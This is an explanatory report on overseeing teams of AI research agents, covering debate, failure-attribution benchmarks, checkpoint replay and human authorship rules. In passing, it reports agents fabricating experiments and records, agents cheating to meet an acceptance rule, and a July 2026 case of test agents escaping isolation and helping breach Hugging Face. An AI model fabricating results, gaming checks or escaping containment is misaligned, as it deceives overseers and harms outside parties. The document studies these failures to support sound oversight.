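That system makes better use of abstention. It uses cases that people have already labeled to set its confidence threshold, searches the web when it is unsure, and passes a case to a person if it is still unsure. An overseer who uses such a system should check how many cases it passes on.

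In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026), "uncertain" means that relevant evidence exists but does not settle the matter. A claim with no real evidence behind it is labeled "refute", because the burden of proof is on the claim. An overseer who takes "refute" to mean that a claim is false will therefore throw out sound work that merely lacks records.

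### Arguments about experiments that may not have happened

Irving and colleagues point out that agents cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody shows the coin. The evidence the debaters reveal also has to be real. In the tumor debate, the plate map settles the dispute only if it records what went into the wells. If an agent on the research team invented the map, two honest debaters could reason from it without error and still lead the overseer to a false conclusion.

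Decomposition has the same weakness, since four careful answers based on invented records are still wrong. To find out whether the experiment took place, the overseer needs a record the team could not have written, such as the log from the machine that filled the wells. The opposing agent should have access to this record too, so that it can see and object to any discrepancies.

Many faults in agents' papers can be found without a debate. For example, anyone who can open the result files can see that 87.3% belongs to configuration 7. Debate is more useful when the records are sound and the dispute is about what they mean, such as whether a control was adequate or a conclusion went too far. The study that concluded from six statistics that no signal could work is a good example, because its own AI reviewer had stated the objection in terms a non-specialist could follow.

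For such a claim, an overseer could start with one critique from a capable model outside the team, which must name a file to open or a test to run. Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that this may provide most of the benefit of a full debate, provided the overseer opens the file or runs the test.

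## Finding the agent and step behind an error

When a claim turns out to be false, the overseer needs to know which agent and step caused the error, because everything else that came from that step is now in doubt. Researchers call identifying them "failure attribution". It shows what to repair and recheck, but not which person is accountable for the result.

### Two definitions of the decisive step

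The usual target is the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, define it formally. For each step i of a failed run, imagine a second run that is identical up to that step. The agent then acts correctly at step i, and the team carries on from there. The decisive error is

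i* = the smallest i for which the corrected run succeeds

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a competing definition: the earliest step after which failure is inevitable, because every possible continuation fails. They don't blame an early mistake if a later agent had the job of catching it. The two definitions can give different answers for the same run:

1. A search agent reports that a trial had 400 patients, when it had 40.
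2. An analyst calculates a rate from the 400.
3. A verifier, whose job is to check facts against their sources, approves the result.
4. The team submits it.

Correcting step 1 would have saved the run, so step 1 is the decisive error. But the team could still have recovered until the verifier approved the figure, so Chen and colleagues would name step 3. An overseer should start from the search agent's figure to find which other results are wrong, and from the verifier to stop the next false figure, whichever agent produces it. Anyone who asks an AI tool for "the cause" should specify which of these two errors it should find.

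### The mistake in the invented example

In the invented example, the 87.3% came from the analyst's table, which mixed results from different configurations. If the table had been right, the writer would presumably have copied 85.0% from it, so the decisive error is in the table.

| Point in the run | Part in the failure | Repair | What the repair achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst's table | The decisive error | Rebuild the table from the result files, with the configuration beside every score | The writer gets 85.0%, and every other number taken from the table is corrected too |
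| Writer's sentence | Where the error shows | Change 87.3% to 85.0% | One sentence becomes true, but others based on the table may stay false |
| Critic's approval | A missed catch | Let the critic open the result files, and require it to check numbers against them | The critic may catch this error and similar ones later, but the table stays wrong until someone rebuilds it |

Chen and colleagues' definition attributes the failure to the writer, the last agent that could have prevented it. The writer could have opened the result files, whereas the critic read only the text and could not have seen the error. If the critic had been able to open the files and had been told to check the numbers, the decisive step would have been its approval.

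### Three ways to search a log

An AI model can look for the decisive step in three ways. It can read the whole log at once and name an agent and a step. It can read one step at a time and stop at the first one it identifies as the mistake. Or it can halve the log repeatedly, each time choosing the half that seems to contain the mistake.

The table gives the costs for a log of 64 steps, assuming that the step-by-step reader is given the whole log so far at each call and the halving reader is given only the part still being searched. Chen and colleagues averaged the accuracy figures over three agent systems. They used GPT-4o, an older model, and gave it the correct answer to the task.

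| Method | Model calls | Steps read in total | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 1 | 64 | 62.2% | 28.1% |
| Step by step | Up to 64 | Up to 2,080 | 60.9% | 16.7% |
| Repeated halving | 6 | 126 | 38.9% | 12.9% |

Reading everything at once takes the least compute and was the most accurate of the three methods, but a very long log may not fit in the model's context window, and the model can easily miss details. A model that reads step by step can stop too early, at a mistake that another agent corrects a few steps later. By the end of a long log, it also has as much text to handle as a model that reads everything at once.

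Halving fails because the model can't recover from a wrong choice. If it chooses the correct half 80% of the time, it gets all six choices right only 26% of the time (0.8⁶). The choices are also hard, because the evidence that a step was wrong may be in the other half. For example, the analyst's table looks fine to a reader who can't see the result files.

### How accurate attribution has become

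The first benchmark for this task, Who&When, came out in May 2025. It has 184 failed runs, in which experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. A team designed by people produced 58 of the runs, and teams that software assembled for each task produced the other 126. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-4o, given the whole log at once, named the right agent in 51% to 54% of the runs and the right step in about 13%.

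Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it was given to read. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the runs, a developer could not reliably find the cause from such a log. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, released in April 2026, has 220 failed runs with the full input to every step. Their best method for reading logs, which lets an agent look up individual steps as needed, correctly identified the agent behind the error in 65.9% of the runs and the step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, the figures fell to 54% and 17%.

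EMFA (Liao and colleagues, October 2026) starts from the step where the failure became visible and works backwards through the information each step used. A language model then goes through those steps in order and notes where an error entered, was passed on or was corrected. The method also looks for loops in which agents repeat the same attempt without progress. This gives at most four suspects, and the model judges which one, if repaired, would have saved the run.

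| Accuracy on Who&When | Designed team: agent | Designed team: step | Assembled teams: agent | Assembled teams: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Whole log at once | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| Step by step | 34.3% | 6.9% | 28.3% | 17.8% |
| Repeated halving | 36.2% | 6.9% | 30.1% | 16.6% |
| CHIEF, an earlier method | 72.4% | 29.3% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
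| EMFA | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

For the assembled teams, all three basic methods were worse than random choice at finding the step behind an error. EMFA is far better, but its lead over CHIEF is small. On the designed team's 58 runs, the lead is about two runs.

EMFA's results also come from GPT-4o. A newer model might do better, although the three newer open-weight models that Liao and colleagues tried all did worse at finding the step.

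Early mistakes are especially hard to find. In one of Chen and colleagues' systems, where a lead agent directs a fixed group of specialists, the faulty step was correctly identified for 8% of errors in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. This is a problem for research because a mistake in the plan can affect everything after it.

### Scores that a simple rule can match

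Some benchmark scores are weak evidence of skill. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found test sets on which a rule that always names the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time. In their own collection, most of the agents gave up, and the convention is to label such a run at the point where the agent stopped. When the researchers kept only failures whose decisive step a replay could confirm, the rule did about as well as chance.

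Inserting an error can also leave traces that reveal its location. *Who&When Pro*, a successor to Who&When, has 12,326 failures, each made by replaying a successful run up to some point and then inserting an error. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 of these failures from an agent that plays text games. In all but one, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the inserted error, so a program could find the error by picking the last step with any reasoning.

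Xu and Gao trained two small models on these runs, and both scored nearly 100%. When other reasoning filled the gap after the error, the models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points. Methods such as *AgenTracer*, which trains a small model partly on planted faults, may have the same weakness, although AgenTracer also did well on Who&When's natural failures.

GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3, which had no such training, found 56% to 59% of the inserted errors and lost at most 9 points from the same change. On 55 natural failures from another benchmark, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each found 30 (54.5%).

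In tests mostly on web research, programming and games, current methods find the right agent in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of failed runs, and the exact step in a third to three-fifths. Nobody has published comparable figures for teams that write papers, so an overseer should treat the step a method identifies as the place to start reading.

### Restoring a checkpoint and correcting one step

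A log can show that a step came before a failure, but not that it caused the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who blames a step should test the claim by experiment. The overseer restores the state saved just before that step, corrects only that step, and lets the same agents continue. Rerunning the whole task is a weaker test because, as *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) points out, later steps may differ for unrelated reasons.

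*DoVer* (2025) lists existing tools that let a person rewind a run, edit a message and continue, but editing by hand takes a lot of work. Chen and colleagues automated a short version of this process that corrects a suspected step and checks the next three. It raised the share of correctly identified steps from 30.3% to 33.3%. DiscoveryAgent's developers also used a checkpoint to rerun the rounds after the test-data download.

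The effort required depends on how much work follows the correction. In the invented example, the overseer would restore the state from before the analyst made the table, supply a correct table, and rerun only the writer and the critic. The 12 experiments came earlier, so they would not need to be repeated. Testing a suspected mistake by the planner would mean repeating all of them.

A correction also has to cover everything the mistake affected. If the overseer corrects the analyst's message but leaves the mixed table on the disk, the writer may open the old file, and the test will then wrongly indicate that the analyst didn't cause the error.

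A checkpoint may be incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 checkpoints of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, then continued from each with a fixed script. Five copies restored from the same checkpoint always agreed, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The checkpoints had not saved the position in the sequence of random numbers. Once they did, the copies matched the original run in all 24 cases.

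Comparing the copies with one another would not have revealed this fault. An overseer should first restore a checkpoint, change nothing, and compare the result with the original run. An exact match may be impossible if the agents use a commercial model over the internet, because such models can give different answers to the same prompt. In that case, the overseer can compare how often the runs succeed.

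### Why one re-run is not enough

Agents behave partly at random, so a failed run may succeed on a second try even if nobody corrects anything. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) measured this with 62 failed runs from a simulated online shop, where agents handled refunds, recalls and damaged stock. When the researchers restored a run at a random step and repeated the agent's original action, the run succeeded 27.7% of the time.

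Suppose an overseer has five suspects, none of which is the real cause, and corrects each of them once. If each re-run has a 28% chance of succeeding anyway, the chance that at least one of the five "corrections" appears to work is about 80%. Repeating each test helps a lot:

| Rule for accepting a suspect | A useless correction passes | A correction that works 80% of the time passes |
|---|---|---|
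| One re-run succeeds | 28% | 80% |
| At least 4 of 5 re-runs succeed | 2% | 74% |
| At least 7 of 10 re-runs succeed | 0.7% | 88% |

The overseer won't usually know the 28% in advance, and it varies from step to step. Canale and Soulis therefore ran a placebo for every correction: they restored the same state, repeated the original action, and let the agent continue. They did this five times with the correction and five times without it, and calculated

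causal repair = success rate with the correction − success rate with the original action

In one run, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and the final check found a required email missing or incomplete. Nine of the 13 AI models that diagnosed the run rewrote the email at step 43. For seven of them, all five re-runs succeeded, compared with one of five for the placebo, which gives a causal repair of 80 points. Another model changed a refund at step 42, and all five of its re-runs failed. The placebo for that step, which repeated the original refund, succeeded three times out of five, so the model's causal repair was −60 points. A single re-run from step 42 would probably have succeeded without any correction, which could have been mistaken for a successful repair.

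Across the 62 runs, the 13 models' average causal repair ranged from 32 to 51 points. Grok 4.7 scored highest, but no two models differed statistically significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Repairs worked better at the step that most other models had also chosen (48 points) than elsewhere (31 points). A sensible procedure is therefore to ask several models which step caused the error and first test the step most of them name by replay.

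A successful repair doesn't prove that the corrected step was the earliest cause. In the invented example, correcting the writer's sentence also removes the 87.3%. The overseer therefore has to test the earlier suspected steps too. The decisive error is the earliest one whose correction reliably fixes the output.

### What makes research harder

Canale and Soulis could compare each final state with a list of correct refunds, stock changes and emails. A research paper has no such list, and an agent can fail without any error message (*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, 2026). In Chen and colleagues' tests, withholding the correct answer lowered the accuracy of their best log-reading method from 65.9% to 59.1% for identifying the agent behind an error and from 30.3% to 26.1% for identifying the step.

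An overseer can often build a narrower test from the claim that failed. For the invented team, a program could count a re-run as a success if the score in the paper equals the score in the released configuration's result file. But if the fault is an overstated conclusion, a person has to read the result of every re-run.

A failure may also have several causes. Suppose the mixed table exists and the scoring script also counts blank answers as correct, so configuration 4's true score is 82.0%. Correcting only the table gives 85.0%, which is still wrong, and correcting only the script leaves a score from the wrong configuration. No single correction makes the run succeed, so by the usual definition it has no decisive error. The overseer would have to correct both faults, then put each one back separately to see its effect.

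Even experts disagree about which steps are at fault. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts each marked the faulty steps in 289 failed runs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by only one. The experts had to decide for themselves what a good run would look like, and one may expect a web search where another would accept a calculation. The paper suggests ranking steps by how many reviewers mark them. It also reports that combining models from different families gave better rankings than asking one model three times.

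Some failures contain no wrong step. Naagarajan and Streif used replay to check for a step that made success impossible, and confirmed one in only 66 of 596 failures. In most of the others, the agent stopped while the goal was still achievable. A missing control experiment is the same kind of failure, since every step the team took may have been correct. Comparing the log with the plan is a better way to find the omission than looking for an agent or step to blame.

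Sometimes the fault is in the task. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* cites an analysis of 10,000 runs that found a badly specified plan did more harm than no plan. If the invented team's instructions had said "summarize the best scores" without mentioning the released configuration, the analyst might have done exactly as told. Replacing the analyst would not help, because the next one would get the same instructions.

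*Verifying the Verifiers* describes a system that tries to separate task defects from agent mistakes. The system worked best when its AI judge could run code and tests, in which case it agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with one another. But it was tested on programming tasks, and it is easier to show that a test is defective than that a research question is vague.

Finally, the log may not contain the step that caused the error. If the analyst merged the results in a temporary script and never saved it, the log shows 12 sound result files and then one mixed table. The overseer can tell that the error arose between them, and probably that the analyst made it, but not whether the analyst chose the wrong files or sorted the rows badly. Rebuilding the table from the result files corrects the paper either way. To prevent the same mistake in the next project, the overseer needs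 a log that includes the script and what the analyst was given to read.

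## Who answers for the result

The overseer can learn what to repair by tracing the 87.3% to the analyst's table, but the analyst can't answer for the mistake because it is a program with no money or reputation to lose, and it may have stopped running weeks ago. A person or an organization has to answer for it. Agreeing on which one is hard, partly because "responsible" can mean several things.

| Relation to the result | Question | In the invented example |
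|---|---|---|
| Cause | Whose action produced the error? | The analyst agent's |
| Accountability | Who must explain the result and correct it? | Whoever signed the paper |
| Liability | Who can face a penalty or have to pay damages? | Possibly the signatory, the employer or the system's developer, depending on contracts and the law |
| Credit | Who deserves recognition for what is right in the work? | Disputed |

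An agent can cause a result without being able to answer for it. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to communicate. Around 700 of them then helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face could demand an explanation only from OpenAI. Törnberg concludes that accountability has to rest with identifiable people or organizations that operate the agents, backed by records of what the agents did and which models they ran on.

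### What publishers and conferences require

Most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors. In a position statement, COPE (2023) rules out AI tools as authors because they cannot take responsibility for the work, declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. Human authors are "fully responsible for the content of their manuscript", including the parts an AI produced, and therefore "liable for any breach of publication ethics". The American Mathematical Society has adopted the statement and includes it in *Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

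The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) has more detailed rules. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must do all of the following:

- contribute substantially to the design of the work, or to collecting, analyzing or interpreting the data
- draft the text or review it critically
- approve the final version
- agree to be accountable for all of the work, by making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity

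General supervision of a research group does not qualify anyone as an author. Agents can't be accountable, and a person who only collected their output did not contribute to the research, so a paper that agents made from start to finish may have no eligible author. Someone who chose the question and wrote the specification has a better claim to authorship.

ICMJE (2026) expanded the rules in January. The new section, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, makes humans "ultimately responsible for reviewing and ensuring the accuracy" of anything AI helped to produce. ICMJE also now expects all authors to have "the ability to review the data supporting study results". This requirement is weak, since an author can meet it without ever opening a file, but editors may ask which authors had access to the data and took part in the analysis.

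Springer excludes language models as authors for a similar reason. Under its policy, reproduced in *Top 100 Publishers’ Author Guidelines on Generative Artificial Intelligence*, authorship "carries with it accountability for the work", which a model cannot have. The main machine-learning conferences also hold people responsible. ICML banned text written by language models in 2023, then allowed it in 2024 if the authors took full responsibility. NeurIPS made authors responsible for the entire content of their 2025 papers, including references. For 2026, ICLR required authors to disclose any use of a language model and warned that it could reject papers that broke the rule.

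Disclosure of AI use is spreading quickly, at least in mathematics. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* reports that the share was 4% in April 2026, and that 6% of the August preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution. These counts miss authors who used AI without disclosing it. In *Recommendations on the Use of AI in Scholarly Communication* (2024), the European Association of Science Editors (EASE) asks journals to monitor whether authors follow their AI policies and to publish regular reports on violations.

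### Is it reckless to sign without opening the records?

The authorship rules make the signatory responsible for everything but don't specify how much to check. Research misconduct rules come closer to doing so, because a finding of misconduct depends on what the signatory knew.

The main US rule on research misconduct covers research funded by the Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health. The current version has applied to universities since January 1, 2026. It defines misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism and excludes honest error. Investigators must show that the conduct departed significantly from accepted practice and that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Acting recklessly includes reporting results "with indifference to a known risk" of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism.

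Suppose a paper turns out to report an experiment that the agents never ran. The assessment of the person who signed it would depend on the circumstances:

| What the signatory did | Likely assessment |
|---|---|
| Didn't know that agents can invent results, and trusted the critic's approval | Careless, but perhaps not reckless, because the risk has to be known |
| Knew that agents can invent results, and signed without opening any record | Probably reckless |
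| Traced the main claims, had an outside auditor check the rest, and missed the false one | Honest error |
| Saw an auditor's well-supported warning about the experiment, and signed anyway | Knowing, or at least reckless |

The definition doesn't mention AI agents, so these assessments are interpretations, not settled law. But the first excuse is getting weaker. About half the papers in *Into the Unknown* claimed work that the agents hadn't done, and anyone who uses research agents professionally can be expected to know that this happens.

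Human co-authors often sign without opening one another's data, and ICMJE expects authors to have confidence in the integrity of their co-authors' contributions. But an agent is not a co-author under ICMJE's rules, so the signatory can't presume the integrity of its work in the same way.

The invented team's 87.3% is a harder case because it is a real number attached to the wrong configuration. A signatory who never opened the result files may have been negligent without committing misconduct. The signatory still has to correct the paper, even if no one was at fault.

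### The case for one human signatory

In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Pennock (2026) argues that agents can't be authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible for their contributions. The scientists who use them have to oversee them carefully, disclose what they did, and answer questions from other scientists and the public. This position helps in practice because outsiders know whom to ask, and someone with a reputation to lose has a reason to check the work before signing.

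A person can sign off on a result without having done all the work. Bjerre (2026), in *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*, regards an author as the person who can answer for a text, even if it has other sources. As evidence that AI can share the thinking while people keep responsibility, Bjerre cites a randomized trial in which an AI second opinion raised 70 clinicians' diagnostic accuracy from 75% to 82%. But the clinicians could check the AI's suggestion against their own reading of the case, and an overseer who sees only a paper has no comparable check.

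Human scientists also put their names on work they could not check. *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), by the philosopher John Hardwig, discusses a physics paper with 99 authors. No single author had all the evidence for its conclusion, and some may not have known how others had arrived at a particular number. Hardwig argued that either a person can know such a conclusion without having all the evidence, or only the group knows it. In 1991, he added that relying on colleagues is reasonable only if they are honest, competent and careful, so scientific knowledge depends partly on their character.

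A human colleague has a career at stake and will probably still be around next year to answer questions. With a team of agents, the overseer needs another basis for trust. An agent's closest equivalent to a track record is its model's measured error rate on similar work, which can change with the next version, as it did between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

*Responsibility is not required for authorship* (2025), in the Journal of Medical Ethics, challenges COPE's reasoning. It accepts that an AI cannot be answerable for a paper, but argues that science doesn't really demand this of human authors either. Hardwig's 99 physicists support that argument if being answerable means being able to defend every step. ICMJE asks less of authors, who must be able to say which co-author is responsible for which part and must see that questions get resolved.

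One of the 99 physicists could get a question answered by forwarding it to the colleague who made the measurement. Someone who signs an agent-written paper has no such colleague and must find the answer in the records. A signatory without records has promised answers that may be impossible to give.

The one-signatory rule can be unfair to a signatory who had little control over the work. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its speed sensors iced up and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practiced, yet they received much of the public blame.

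The comparison with agent teams holds only partly. The pilots had seconds to understand what was happening and no way to hand the plane back, whereas an overseer can usually wait a week or refuse to sign. Blaming the overseer is fair if they really had that choice, but much less fair if their employer demanded a signature by Friday and the vendor would not release the logs.

### Dividing responsibility

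In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described what he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. Thompson preferred to judge individuals by what they contributed and whether they acted knowingly and freely. He rejected the two usual answers. Blaming whoever is at the top punishes people for things they could not have known or prevented, and blaming the whole organization holds no individual member responsible.

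In a team of agents, many of the contributors are not people, so Thompson's test has to apply to the people who set the team up. In the invented example, someone configured the critic to read only the text, and someone at the institution may have given the overseer only two hours to review the paper. The developer's software may not have saved the analyst's script, and the journal may not have asked for the result files. None of these people wrote the 87.3% figure, but each made the error more likely or harder to find.

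In *Accountability and values in radically collaborative research*, Eric Winsberg, Bryce Huebner and Rebecca Kukla (2014) examined large scientific collaborations. Researchers constantly make choices that depend on values and interests, such as how much risk of a false positive to accept. When hundreds of people make such choices in different places, nobody can account for their combined effect on the result. Winsberg and colleagues argued that accountability therefore requires a model of the collaboration, including the participants' interests and how these shaped the methods.

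Agents make part of this easier because a trace can record far more of their choices than any laboratory records of its staff's. The agents' equivalent of human participants' interests is what the system rewards, such as a review score above 6. In Vaid's experiments, one sentence about which code the system would accept led many agents to cheat. An account of how an agent team reached its result should therefore include the instructions, the scoring rule and the stopping condition, and name the people who chose them.

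When several parties share responsibility, they can easily end up blaming each other, the developer pointing to the user's instructions and the user to the developer's logs. The best protection is to assign the duties before the run. The developer can promise complete logs, the institution can reserve time for checking, and the journal can state which records it will require. One named person should still answer to outsiders for the whole paper. That person can pursue whoever failed to do their part, which readers have no means of doing.

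### The dispute over credit in mathematics

Some people want to name the AI as an author, mainly so readers know where the work came from. Mathematicians have argued about this most, because AI systems have produced entire proofs.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published on June 2, 2026, opposes it. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the declaration, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. It recommends that responsibility for correctness stay "exclusively with the human authors", along with the credit, because AI "may obscure, but does not replace, the collective human labor behind a result".

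AI companies have taken other approaches to authorship. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) describes a paper that lists only "OpenAI" as its author and addresses a geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős. The blog had named the employees who prompted the system and checked the proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the whole company had contributed, and that it was wrong to single out the people at the end of the process. Quanta Magazine reported in November 2026 that Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author.

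When OpenAI announced ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, it argued that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how the proof came about. It credited its system with the arguments and added that "we take responsibility for their correctness". Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, by the mathematician Michael Harris, who helped write the Leiden Declaration, quotes the statement.

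Harris points out that this conflicts with the rules of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a major computer science publisher. The ACM requires every author to be an identifiable human who takes full responsibility for the content, and it does not allow a group to sign as one author. OpenAI would have to name people to publish in an ACM journal. One of Harris's co-authors on the declaration called the company's approach "very clever and extremely political", because it takes "all responsibility and no credit".

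Readers of the newsletter disagreed with one another too. One argued that whoever gets credit for a work should also take the blame, so a company that wants credit for its AI's successes should accept liability for the harm its AI does. Another thought the ACM should allow an AI as co-author, because every human author already answers for the entire paper and adding an AI would not reduce anyone's responsibility.

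OpenAI and the Leiden group agree that software can't answer for a proof. They disagree about whether a company can take responsibility without naming a person, and about who gets the credit. A company has more money than any employee and may outlast them all, which helps if someone is owed compensation. But a reader who doesn't understand a step in the proof needs a person to ask.

Readers also need more than correctness. *No. 031* (Torres, 2026) describes a public repository, announced on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog on October 24, where volunteers revise OpenAI's October papers. They add missing citations and clarify proofs that are hard to follow, which authors normally do themselves.

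theHigherGeometer (2026) reposted a comment by Giovanni Mongardi about credit for AI proofs. It compares two mathematicians. One buys a finished paper, learns what is in it and rewrites it. The other gives a known question to a language model, understands the answer and writes it up. Everyone condemns the first and some accept the second, but Mongardi thinks nobody could tell them apart. The comparison leaves out disclosure. If both mathematicians honestly said where their results came from, readers could tell them apart.

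Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes crediting people only for what standard AI tools could not have produced, such as choosing the problem, creating a concept or taking mathematical responsibility for the result. On that view, checking an agent's proof and answering for it is itself a contribution, although an ordinary author list doesn't show who did it.

### What Agents4Science tried

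Agents4Science, a one-day online conference organized from Stanford University in October 2025, required every paper to have an AI system as its first author and allowed people to be co-authors. AI models reviewed the submissions, and human experts then assessed the best ones. The conference accepted 48 of more than 300 submissions. Some of the experts found papers that were technically competent but of little scientific interest.

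Authors also had to complete a checklist stating how much of the hypothesis, experiments, analysis and writing came from the AI. The checklist is more useful to an overseer than the AI's place in the list of authors, because it indicates which parts a person worked on. But it doesn't record who checked the work. Törnberg similarly notes that the conference demonstrated that agents can fill the familiar roles of author and reviewer, but didn't settle what rules should govern them.

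A journal could name the AI system in a statement of contributions and reserve the list of authors for people who can answer for the work. Readers would then learn where the proof or analysis came from without mistaking the software for someone they can hold to account.

### Time, authority and expertise

Signing off on a result means little if the overseer had no chance to check it. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, Passi and Singh argue that putting a "human in the loop" often leaves that person with the blame for a failure but not the means to prevent it. Effective overseers need to know what the system can and can't do, see what it is doing, control how it works, and step in early enough to matter. In the systems they observed, developers mostly offered ways to step in, which are of little use to someone who can't tell when to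 use them.

Their main evidence comes from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent compared how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. Its final numbers fell within the accepted range, but when the researchers examined its work, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The laboratory normally calculates an average for each fly, then averages across the flies. Checking the numbers would not have exposed the shortcut, and someone who didn't know why variation between flies matters might have accepted it even after reading the code.

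Time is just as important. Passi and Singh describe a study in which five agents exchanged 90 messages while answering a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The messages totaled 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 250 words a minute. A research project can produce thousands of times as much. More reliable agents don't necessarily make the overseer's job easier, because people stop looking closely when a system is nearly always right.

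Passi and Singh want institutions to decide in advance who may stop a run, withdraw the agents' access, inspect the traces, demand a rerun or refuse a result. Institutions should train those people and count the checking as part of their jobs. They should also make access to the relevant logs and the right to an independent review conditions of adopting the system, so that they don't have to rely on the vendor's goodwill after something goes wrong.

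These recommendations are sensible, but Passi and Singh didn't test whether overseers who have more time and authority catch more errors. The fieldwork also provides little information about how much staff time oversight takes. If checking a paper properly takes two people three days, an institution with two overseers can responsibly approve fewer than two papers a week, however many the agents write.

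### A sign-off statement

A sign-off statement records what the signatories checked and what they did not. Kretschmer's *On AI Disclosures* (2026) calls for journals and conferences to require detailed disclosure of AI use, and opens with a sample disclosure. The sample names the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lists the tasks the model helped with, such as finding examples and assembling the bibliography, and states that a human did all the writing. A sign-off statement should describe the checking just as specifically.

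The statement also protects an honest signatory if an error turns up later, because it is evidence that they were not indifferent. It does not protect someone who lists a serious gap and approves the paper anyway, so the signatories should explain why they consider the remaining gaps acceptable.

The example below is for a corrected version of the invented paper, with 200 claims. The names are invented too.

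| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result approved | The released program, configuration 4, answers 85.0% of 1,000 test questions correctly, one point below the best earlier program. This approval covers only the version of the paper and files with the hashes listed in the appendix. |
| Who did the work | Ana Ruiz chose the question and wrote the specification. Five AI agents planned and ran the experiments, analyzed the results and wrote the paper. The appendix lists their models and instructions. |
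| Main claims | Ruiz opened the result files for both scores and confirmed that each belongs to the right program and that both programs took the same test (3 claims). |
| Audit | An audit agent from a different developer checked all 200 claims against the files. It passed 172, including the 3 main claims, and flagged 28. Ruiz read the evidence for all 28, corrected 9 and found the other 19 sound. |
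| Random sample | Tom Lind, who had no part in the project, traced 30 of the other 169 passed claims. All 30 were supported. |
| Rerun | Lind ran configuration 4 on a clean computer and got 85.0%. He used the team's own scoring script. |
| Not checked | No person traced the remaining 139 claims. Nobody rewrote the scoring script or tested the program on new questions. The analyst's temporary script is missing. |
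| Why the gaps are acceptable | The paper reports a negative result, and nobody will deploy the program because of it. Anyone who wants to rely on the exact score should first have the scoring script rewritten independently. |
| Time and authority | Ruiz spent 14 hours on these checks and Lind spent 9. Either could have refused approval, and both had access to every surviving record. |
| Who answers | Ruiz will answer questions about the whole paper and publish any correction. Lind answers for the sample and the rerun. The institute will keep the records for ten years and name a replacement if either of them leaves. |
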